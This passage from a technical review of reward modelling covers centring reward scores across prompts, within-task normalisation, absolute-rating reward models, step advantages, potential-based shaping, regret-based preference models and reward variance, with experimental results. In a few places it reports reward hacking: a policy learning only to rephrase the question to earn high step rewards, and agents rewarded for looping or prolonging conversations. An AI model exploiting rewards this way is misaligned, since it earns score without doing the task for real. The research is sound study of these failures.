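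Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Selecting by raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33. Centring the scores did not change the order of answers within any prompt, but it lowered the mean rating for all six models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of kept answers replaced | Mean rating of answers removed | Mean rating of answers added | Change in mean rating |
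|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

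Centring shifted the selection from prompts with good answers towards prompts with poor ones. Depending on the reward model, the third of prompts with the best-rated answers lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places, and the third with the worst-rated answers gained 28 to 91. For example, a good answer that scores 5 has a centred score of 0 if the references for its prompt average 5. It then ranks below a mediocre answer that scores 2 on a prompt whose references average 1, because that answer's centred score is 1.

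The three models trained on comparisons lost about as much as, or more than, those trained on ratings. Their training never compared one prompt's level with another's, but the levels still helped to pick better answers.

Errors in dividing the places among prompts also lowered the mean rating far more than errors in ranking answers. With raw scores, choosing the ideal number of answers from each prompt, without changing any ranking, would have raised the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points. The first gain is somewhat inflated because only one person rated each answer, and the ideal choice partly fits that person's random errors.

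The loss from centring appeared at every fraction kept, from 10% to 70%. When the researchers let separate prompts decide how much of the reference mean to subtract, the best amount was nearly always zero. Other data gave similar results:

- On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.
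- On summaries of news articles, it lowered the share of important content covered for five of the six models, though only four of the declines were clear.
- With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges on HelpSteer, it lowered the mean rating by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

The size of the loss depended on which model wrote the references. With six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss was smaller for every reward model, and for DPA-Mistral-7B it was too small to distinguish from zero.

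### Training a model on the prompt mean

Centring removes whatever level a finished reward model happens to have. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training could improve that level. When a model learns to predict ratings, its average squared error on the answers to one prompt has two parts:

average squared error = within-prompt error + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose people rate four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the model scores them 3, 2, 2 and 1. The within-prompt error is zero because the differences between the answers' scores are all correct. The second part of the error is 1 because every score is one point too low.

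They trained three versions of Qwen3, an open language model, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version used the full loss, another used a different prompt's mean rating in the second part of the loss, and the third left that part out. They trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping the top 30%.

| Size and training target | Mean rating of kept answers | Within-prompt accuracy |
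|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7B, means from other prompts | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7B, no means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6B, correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6B, means from other prompts | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6B, no means | 3.202 | 0.742 |

Correct means improved the selection by 0.10 to 0.12 points, and they did so in every matched pair of runs. Random selection would give 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81, so at 1.7B the model with correct means achieved 52% of the possible improvement, compared with 39% for the model without means. However, the model without means ranked answers within a prompt slightly better at both sizes, so anyone choosing between the two on a benchmark of A/B comparisons would pick the one that is worse for filtering.

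The most accurate model can also select the best answers. When the researchers trained similar 1.7B models on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the one with correct means selected best and had the highest accuracy, at 0.681, compared with 0.650 for the one without means. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 0.668, but its selected answers were 0.18 points worse.

In the HelpSteer2 experiment, centring also made the model without means 0.16 points worse. Its loss did not reward a correct level, so the useful part of the level must have come from how the network generalises. This fits the suggestion by Hasanaliyev and colleagues that a single scale helps a reward model generalise across prompts.

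### Scores cluster by prompt more than ratings do

The between-prompt variance share is one way to check whether levels that help with selection are also the right size. It is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. In the example with two coding and two factual answers, it is 6.25/6.5, or 96%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use an estimate that corrects for chance, so it can be slightly below zero.

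On HelpSteer2, the share ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 across the six reward models and was −0.01 for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 across eighteen scorers and was 0.26 for the human ratings. Random errors in the ratings lower the human share, and correcting for them could raise the HelpSteer figure to between 0.32 and 0.55, which would close much of the gap. Such errors can't explain the HelpSteer2 result, because correcting a share of zero leaves it at zero. The two datasets also used different raters and procedures. In HelpSteer2, raters scored the answers to a prompt one after another, which may have encouraged them to compare those answers with each other instead of applying one standard to all prompts.

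To find the source of the clustering, the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the answers again. Answers to the same original prompt still had similar scores, probably because they share a topic and style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the part of the mean score that reflects quality depends on scoring each answer together with its prompt, and much of the remaining clustering has little to do with quality.

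A more specific artefact involves prompt length. The researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All the released reward models gave lower scores on the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed.

How much information the level carries also varies between datasets. Some of the correlation on HelpSteer arises because the model and the raters scored the same answers. The model's mean on half the answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 with the human mean on the other half, fairly close to the 0.38 between the human means of the two halves. On Reddit posts, where votes measured quality, the votes for the two halves correlated at 0.54, but the reward models' correlation with the votes was only 0.00 to 0.09, so keeping the raw level would help much less there.

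Fixed raw-score thresholds transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Keeping more of HelpSteer2 wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the accepted answers had similar mean ratings in both datasets. But a developer who needs a fixed amount of data would still have to reset the threshold for each new source.

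The evidence for keeping raw levels comes from small sets of prompts, and the three main pools differ in subject, source and measure of quality all at once. It also concerns the selected answers, not models trained on them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one 1.7-billion-parameter policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. Only 30% of the answers kept by either filter were kept by both, but neither policy beat the other, and each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model. The two judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

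### A common zero and a common unit

Giving two kinds of task the same mean score doesn't make their scores comparable, because a one-point difference can still mean different things in each. Suppose four coding answers score +3, +1, −1 and −3, and four essays score +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. Both groups average zero, but keeping the top two of the eight answers would select the second-best coding answer over the best essay.

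The Bradley–Terry model gives score gaps a unit based on how often people prefer one answer to another. If the reward model is well calibrated, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether the task is coding or essay writing. But the share of people who prefer an answer doesn't measure how much better it is. If 98% of people prefer a program that runs to one that crashes, the gap is 4, and if 73% prefer one essay to another, the gap is 1, but the first difference isn't necessarily four times as important. A reward model may also be more overconfident on one task than on another, and then even the preference probabilities aren't comparable.

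People's ratings of how much better one answer is than another provide more information about the unit of the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains a reward model so that the difference between two scores matches both the direction and the strength of a person's preference. Each rating still compares two answers to the same prompt, so these ratings can't establish a common zero across prompts.

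Dividing by the standard deviation is a simpler way to equalise units. The standard deviations in the example are 2.24 for coding and 0.45 for essays, and after division both groups have scores of ±1.34 and ±0.45. The two highest scores now belong to the best program and the best essay. This correction is sensible if the scales are arbitrary, for example because separately trained reward models scored the two tasks. It is a mistake if the coding answers really vary more in quality, because it makes a small improvement to an essay count as much as a large improvement to a program.

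The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on which answers are used to compute it. Using thousands of answers to one kind of task corrects for that task's scale and preserves the difference between near-ties and clear preferences. GRPO uses only a few answers to one prompt, which erases that difference.

### Normalising within one task

Sometimes scores have no meaning outside the task that produced them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train language models to fix bugs in real software. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails. When all the attempts fail, the policy learns nothing, although some may have come much closer to a fix than others.

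Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), asks the policy itself to compare pairs of attempts that had the same outcome on the same task. For each pair, it states which attempt was better and whether the preference was slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores, and the method standardises them within the group:

z = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

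It sets z-scores between −0.5 and +0.5 to zero, compresses and centres the rest, and rescales them so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1. In the main experiments, it multiplied the results by 0.15 and added them to the rewards of failed attempts. A failed attempt can therefore receive at most 0.15, while a successful one receives 1.

Task-local normalisation is reasonable here, because a separate Bradley–Terry fit for each task provides no common zero, and a unit based on a few comparisons is unreliable. The scores also don't need to be comparable across tasks, since test passes and fails already provide that comparison. But normalising discards the size of the differences between scores. Four failed attempts with scores of 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.0 get extra rewards of +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, and they would get the same rewards if the scores were one-tenth as large. With only two attempts,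 a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, because the z-scores are always +0.71 and −0.71 unless the scores are equal.

The training algorithm can also undo the limit of 0.15. A leave-one-out baseline turns those four rewards into advantages of +0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation again, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A group in which half the attempts pass gets advantages of only +1 and −1, so a self-judged difference between two failed attempts would carry more weight than the difference between passing and failing.

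Wu and colleagues compared BSR with training on test results alone. With BSR, a 14-billion-parameter policy solved 34.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 32.1% under test-only training. A 32-billion-parameter policy solved 35.5% with BSR and 34.4% without it. Random extra rewards of the same size did not produce these gains, which suggests that the policy's comparisons contain useful information. The comparison with test-only training doesn't isolate the effect of standardisation, because BSR also adds the judgements.

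### Training on absolute ratings

Ratings can supply both a zero and a unit if people use the scale in the same way for every prompt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects ratings from ordinary conversations with chatbots. A language model classifies the user's reaction to each answer from their next message. The dataset excludes neutral reactions and contains 186,000 answers, labelled 1 for rejection, 2 for correction of an error, 3 for positive engagement or 4 for explicit satisfaction.

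The reward model, also called WildReward, predicts the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 2.8. Training doesn't assume equal steps between labels, but adding the probabilities counts each step as one point. As with other training on ratings, the labels fix the prompt offset.

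Peng, Qi and colleagues tested whether scores can be compared across prompts, using 948 other answers that each had a positive or negative reaction. They measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one, usually from a different prompt. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on A/B comparisons, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from nearly the same process as its training labels. In the HelpSteer experiment, which used independent human ratings, the answers WildReward selected averaged 3.24, while those selected by the other reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

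Their policy experiment doesn't test whether scores are comparable across prompts either. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers to each prompt, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores wouldn't change which answers those were. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the scores.

User satisfaction also has biases that depend on the prompt. People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so a model trained on their reactions learns to score refusals low. The researchers used a language model to find and correct about 572 such labels. Without these corrections, the share of test pairs in which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Satisfaction may similarly be lower on difficult questions, even when the answer is as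 good as anyone could expect. Training on such labels is suitable for predicting how users will react, but to judge the quality of an answer, developers need ratings with an explicit standard that applies to every prompt.

Coarse ratings may be a cheaper option. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds the labels good, normal and bad to some of the comparison data and trains the model to place each answer in the matching part of a fixed scale. The average score on four reward-model benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. Such benchmarks mostly compare answers to the same prompt, so they would show little of the benefit of a zero point shared across prompts.

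A developer with a few hundred ratings can also leave the reward model as it is and use the ratings to decide how much of the prompt level to keep. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the formula

predicted rating = a + b₁ × (score − reference mean) + b₂ × (reference mean)

on half of the HelpSteer prompts and used it to select answers from the other half. Equal values of b₁ and b₂ reproduce the raw ranking, and b₂ = 0 reproduces the centred one. The fitted formula changed the mean rating of the selected answers by only −0.011 to +0.018 points compared with raw scores, whereas using only the centred score lowered it by 0.08 to 0.35. On this dataset, the raw scores already gave the prompt level about the right weight.

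## Scoring the steps of a longer task by change in expected value

The methods so far give each answer a single score at its end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* calls this an outcome reward, and calls a score for the steps along the way a process reward. With step scores, the comparability problem also arises within a single prompt, because each step starts from a different position.

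A common way to score a step is to let the policy finish the task many times after it and record how often it succeeds. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a mathematics example to show how this can mislead. One step starts from a promising partial solution and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a poor one and raises it by 0.20. If the starting chances were 0.60 and 0.20, the harmful step would score 0.55 and the helpful one only 0.40.

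That ranking is right for some purposes, such as choosing the solution with a 0.55 chance when only one of the two can be continued. But it is wrong as a judgement of the steps, because most of that 0.55 was there before the step.

Raw scores can also reward steps that don't help solve the problem. When Setlur and colleagues used success rates from a strong model as step rewards, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The strong model could solve the problem equally well before and after this step, so the rephrasing got a high score.

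### The advantage of a single step

The remedy is to subtract the value of the position where the step began. The value of a position is the reward that the policy can expect to earn from there on, and

step advantage = immediate reward + value after the step − value before it.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end. As the agent works, the expected value goes from 0.2 to 0.6, then to 0.5, and finally to 1.0.

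| Step | Value before | Value after | Step advantage | Final reward minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Edits an unrelated file | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Writes a fix that passes | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The step advantages add up to 0.8, the total gain from 0.2 to 1.0, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The 1.0 in the last row is the reward itself. One can also treat it as an immediate reward of 1 followed by a value of 0, since no reward remains, but using both a reward of 1 and a final value of 1 would count the reward twice.

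The last column shows the advantages that PPO's critic gives at λ = 1. Each is the sum of the changes in value at that step and all later steps, so the bad edit gets +0.4 when the agent later recovers from it. The value after the edit is 0.5, so over many attempts from there, half succeed and give the edit +0.4, while the other half fail and give it −0.6, for an average of −0.1. The change in value gives −0.1 after a single attempt, but only if the critic's estimates are accurate. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against relying on the critic this heavily when training language models.

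A reward offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out of step advantages, as it does for whole answers. Luck is harder to remove, because when a user's reply or a tool's output follows a step, the change in value reflects that response as well as the step. The step's true advantage is the average change over all possible responses.

### When a progress bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

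Developers often want to add rewards for progress to a task whose real reward comes only at the end. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved when this is safe. Give every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, the factor by which the objective shrinks rewards for each step of delay. This potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, under these conditions:

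- The potential depends only on the position, and γ is the same as in the objective.
- Every step receives its bonus, and the bonuses add up over the task like any other reward.
- If γ = 1, the task eventually ends, and the potential is zero at every ending.

Conversely, for any bonus that lacks this form, there is some task in which adding it makes the wrong policies optimal.

For a language model, a position is the prompt plus the text so far. With γ = 1, the bonuses along an answer add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is −Φ(x) for the prompt x because Φ(end) is zero. This offset depends only on the prompt, so it can't change which answer is best, with or without a KL penalty. An agent also gains nothing by undoing and redoing its work, such as breaking a working function and then repairing it, because the two bonuses cancel.

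If the potential is the expected value, shaping turns the final reward into the step advantages in the table. The last step gets the reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0 − 0.5, for a total of +0.5.

A developer can easily overlook the condition on endings by keeping the final reward and also adding all three changes from the table, including the rise to 1.0. A success then earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and a failure earns 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The difference between them is 2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

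### Progress measured by another policy

Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance that a different policy, which they call the prover, will succeed. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model that predicts this change for each step.

Another policy's value is a valid potential. If the prover's bonuses added up in the usual way, their sum would be the final outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. Adding this sum to the outcome reward with weight α would multiply that reward by 1 + α and shift it by a constant for each prompt. The average update would keep its direction, so the only possible benefit would be less noise.

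Their method credits each bonus only to the step that earned it. In the policy gradient, a step has the weight

(policy's chance of success after the step) + α × (change in the prover's chance).

The bonuses no longer cancel along the answer, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply. This is an inference from the paper's formulas. For example, suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after a shortcut and 80% of the time after a routine step, while the prover succeeds 10% and 60% of the time. With α = 1, the totals are 1.0 for the shortcut and 1.4 for the routine step, before subtracting the prover's starting chance of success from both. The update favours the routine step, although the policy does better with the shortcut.

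Setlur and colleagues accept some disagreement of this kind to get a stronger signal. They prove that, for an idealised policy and exact values, the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the policy might take, and smaller when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. If the policy is its own prover, the average update differs only in size from the one given by the outcome reward alone.

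The prover therefore has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A convenient family of provers is best-of-K, which gives the policy K attempts and counts a success if any of them is correct. If the policy succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with 30%.

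| Prover | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Best-of-4 doubles the contrast between the steps, and best-of-32 almost removes it. In the experiments, best-of-4 also worked best for searching with the smallest model.

To train a PAV, Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from the prover and estimated the chance of success at each point in a solution by sampling further completions from there. They then trained a language model to predict these estimates. The policies were Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers.

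They first used the verifier in beam search, which extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps the most promising. With the same computing budget, this was over 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking the one that an outcome verifier scored highest. The saving in computation is less clear, because the paper's summary gives 1.5 to 5 times, while its results section gives 5 times for the largest model and 10 times for the other two.

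In reinforcement learning with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the PAV policies were over 7% more accurate than policies trained on outcomes alone, and matched their accuracy in about one-sixth of the training iterations. That count excludes the many completions needed to train the verifier beforehand. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it, so the benefit can't come from imitating a stronger model.

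These 2024 results clearly improved on earlier automatic step scores, which had outperformed outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. The results come from mathematics, where success is clearly defined. Human preferences about part of a task are harder to interpret.

### What people express when they compare parts of a task

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which asked people to compare short clips, assumed that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. This is the partial-return model:

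P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a segment leads. Their alternative uses regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

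P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

Here V\* is the value of a position if the agent acts optimally from then on. The first formula applies when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck, so a person who follows the regret model won't favour buying a lottery ticket just because it happened to win.

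Suppose each move costs 1, and two segments of two moves both start three moves from the goal. One goes towards the goal and ends one move away from it. The other goes in the opposite direction and ends five moves away. Both have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50% preference for each. The regrets are

−3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 and −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4,

and the regret model predicts a 98% preference for the segment that approaches the goal.

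The models make identical predictions for two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same position and nothing follows either of them, so the extra terms cancel. The choice of model matters only for fragments or single turns in a longer conversation.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

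On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the option a person chose a probability of 57%, and the partial-return model gave it 54%. The difference is modest, and people's choices were far noisier than the 98% in the example suggests. A separate test supports the idea behind the regret model more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in returns, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

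The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model when there were few preferences to learn from, though both always did with large samples. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than random driving.

This is decent evidence that people take a segment's start and end into account, but it comes from one simple game with explicit payoffs, which participants were trained to understand. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and a person comparing two half-finished essays may have no clear idea of how well either could turn out.

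### Treating a learned advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what many reward models have learned if people's choices do follow regret. The usual training gives every step a number and adjusts the numbers until the difference between two segments' sums predicts which segment people choose. If people choose by regret, a step's number approximates its optimal advantage rather than its reward. Optimal advantage is the negative of regret, so it is zero for the best step and negative for any other, whereas an advantage measured against the current policy's average can be positive.

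Using exact optimal advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The best step at every position gets a reward of 0 and all others get less, so the policy that maximises the sum takes the best step every time. This is potential-based shaping again, with V\* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, because the reward reflects the full loss from a mistake immediately, and the discount no longer affects which policy is best.

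The problem arises because adding a constant to every step's score raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. In the example with the goal, a move towards it has an optimal advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. A learned scorer that gives these moves +1.5 and −0.5 fits the comparisons equally well. With those scores, going straight to the goal from three moves away earns only 4.5, while each step away and back adds 1, so an agent that maximises the sum will walk back and forth forever.

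An agent that simply takes the highest-scoring step at each position would still walk to the goal. The error lies in summing the scores.

Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent that sums the scores would never finish the task if some path back to its starting point had a positive sum. If every such path had a negative sum, the agent would always finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. They ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, with artificial preferences that followed the regret model. Summing the scores performed differently from picking the best step in only 75 simulations, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. The mistake of summing was therefore usually harmless in these worlds, but serious when it affected performance.

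One fix is to subtract the highest score at each position from every score there, so that the best step always earns 0. This removed the difference in all 90 of Knox and colleagues' grid worlds. They still advise against it, because it can change the best policy if people were actually judging by partial return. They prefer to include comparisons in which a segment reaches the end of the task and then stays there with zero reward. These comparisons gave the scores a known zero point and moved the highest scores closer to zero, though not all the way.

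Training a language model on single answers avoids the problem. Each answer is the whole task, so the algorithm never adds scores across turns, and the answer with the highest reward also has the highest optimal advantage. The problem returns if a developer sums a reward model's scores over a conversation. If typical answers score 5, each extra turn adds about 5 to the total, and the policy is rewarded for prolonging the conversation. If they score −5, it is rewarded for ending the conversation early. The prompt offset, which is harmless within one turn, could therefore affect how long conversations last.

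### Learning the policy without a separate reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the free constant by never learning a separate score for each step. They use a standard result for policies that are rewarded for staying somewhat random:

optimal advantage of a step = α log π\*(step | position)

Here π\* is the best such policy and α sets how random it is. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) puts the policy's own log-probabilities into the regret model and trains the policy directly on people's choices, with the loss

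−log σ(α × [sum of log π over the preferred segment − sum of log π over the rejected one]).

Suppose α = 1, and the policy gives each of the two steps in the preferred segment a probability of 0.5 and each of the two in the rejected segment a probability of 0.25. The summed log-probabilities differ by 1.39, so the policy implies an 80% probability of the observed preference. Adding a constant to all the log-probabilities would be invalid, because the probabilities at each position would no longer sum to 1. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one complete answer and both answers have the same prompt.

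CPL did well on six simulated robot tasks, using preferences from a program that estimated regret. With one comparison per segment and no camera images, it beat earlier methods on five of the six. It also trained 1.6 times as fast as the main alternative, which learns a reward first. With real human preferences, the results were mixed. On one walking task, CPL scored 48 and the reward-learning method scored 72, while on a hopping task CPL scored 109 and the reward-learning method scored 89. These datasets had only 100 or 500 human choices each. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking task followed fixed rules that didn't match regret.

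### Step advantages on reward-model scores

Setlur and colleagues tested step advantages on problems with checkable answers, and Venkatraman and colleagues tested their critics on such problems too. Li and colleagues compared PPO with group-mean methods using rewards from a preference-trained model, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. PPO showed no clear gain from crediting each token separately, but its critic may have been too inaccurate for a gain to appear.

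Replacing the critic with sampled completions would take a lot of computation. A reward model trained on complete answers cannot reliably score a partial one, so a developer would have to sample several completions of each partial answer and average their scores. If the scores vary as much as in the coding example, the difference between two means of eight completions has a typical error of 0.25, much larger than the loss of 0.1 from the bad edit in the table. Even with only eight completions per step, an answer with ten steps would need about 80.

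Sampling more completions would reduce the noise but not the reward model's mistakes. If the model overvalues lists, as the reward models of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did, the step that begins a list would get a positive advantage however many completions the developer sampled.

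## Testing the two kinds of score against human A/B choices

Human A/B choices can't show whether raw rewards or advantages are better predictors if the advantages are the raw rewards minus V(x). Both answers to a prompt have the same V(x), so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The two kinds of score therefore tie in accuracy and calibration, whatever people choose.

A separately trained advantage scorer can do better on such a test, as the Advantage Model did on calibration, but the gain comes from its training, not from subtracting the expected value.

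Human choices could distinguish between the two kinds of score if the two answers came from different prompts. A labeler would see a request for code and a factual question, each with an answer, and decide which answer served its own prompt better. In the earlier example, the worse code answer has a higher raw score than the better factual answer (5 against 1) but a lower advantage (−0.5 against +0.5). Standard A/B datasets contain no such pairs, and the comparison is harder than usual because the labeler needs one standard for both tasks.

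### Three tests and what each can detect

The table shows which changes to the scores can affect the result of each test.

| Change to the scores | Held-out A/B choices: accuracy | Held-out A/B choices: calibration | Selection across prompts, against absolute ratings | Human A/B choices between trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each prompt's expected reward | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
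| Dividing all scores by one constant | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applying a bounded curve to the lead over one reference answer | No | Yes | Only through the reference score | Yes |
| Training the scorer with bounding losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Subtracting the expected value can change which answers are selected when answers to different prompts are compared, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that selecting by raw score usually gave better answers. That result doesn't carry over to training a policy, because the average update depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

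Developers subtract a baseline mainly to improve training, so the informative test is to train one policy on each kind of score and ask people which policy's answers they prefer. The entry for subtraction is only "possibly" because the same policy is best under both scores, so any effect must come from noise, an inaccurate critic or stopping training early. The contrastive-reward experiments compared trained policies this way, but they also changed the effective KL penalty.

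### Reward variance

Even when two scorers do differ in A/B accuracy, the more accurate one may train the worse policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with a quantity they call reward variance:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − V(x))² over answers y drawn from the policy

Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy writes independently. Learning slows when reward variance is low or when gradient variance is high.

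In the one-parameter example, the average update for a 50/50 policy is a quarter of the gap between the two scores. A reward model that scores the coding answers 6 and 5 produces an average update of 0.25. One that scores them 5.51 and 5.49 also ranks them correctly, but its average update is 0.005, so the policy moves in the right direction 50 times more slowly.

Their first theorem extends this to language models that write token by token. It covers rewards between −1 and 1 and training with exact gradients in very small steps. The training time before the policy's expected reward on a prompt rises by γ is at least

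C × (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3),

where C = min{1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β))} / (8L²J²).

Here the reward variance is that of the starting policy, L is the maximum answer length in tokens, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and J is the maximum rate at which the network's next-token scores change with its parameters during training. If the average reward variance falls to one-eighth, the minimum time doubles. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and true quality, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure.

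The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks as reward variance falls. That result alone would still allow the gradient to start small and then grow rapidly, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, which limits how fast the gradient can recover. C is tiny for long answers because it has L² in its denominator, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict how long a real training run will take. The theorem also gives only a minimum training time, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

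Two further theorems cover a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer:

- For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one does it quickly. The accurate model puts the answers in the right order but gives nearly equal scores to all the likely ones. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest and ranks the others backwards. With 100 possible answers, it ranks at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. The time it needs is proportional to at most 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good answer, provided the KL penalty is weak enough.
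- The best reward model can differ between two starting policies of equal quality. If a reward model gives a high score only to an answer that one policy often writes and the other almost never does, it trains the first policy quickly and the second very slowly.

### When a less accurate reward model taught faster

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B. They used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judges, and its scores defined true quality. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own answers varied across the five models from 0% to 100%, and the pairs for the other prompts came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which kept their order but made the gaps between them small. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring them.

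| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
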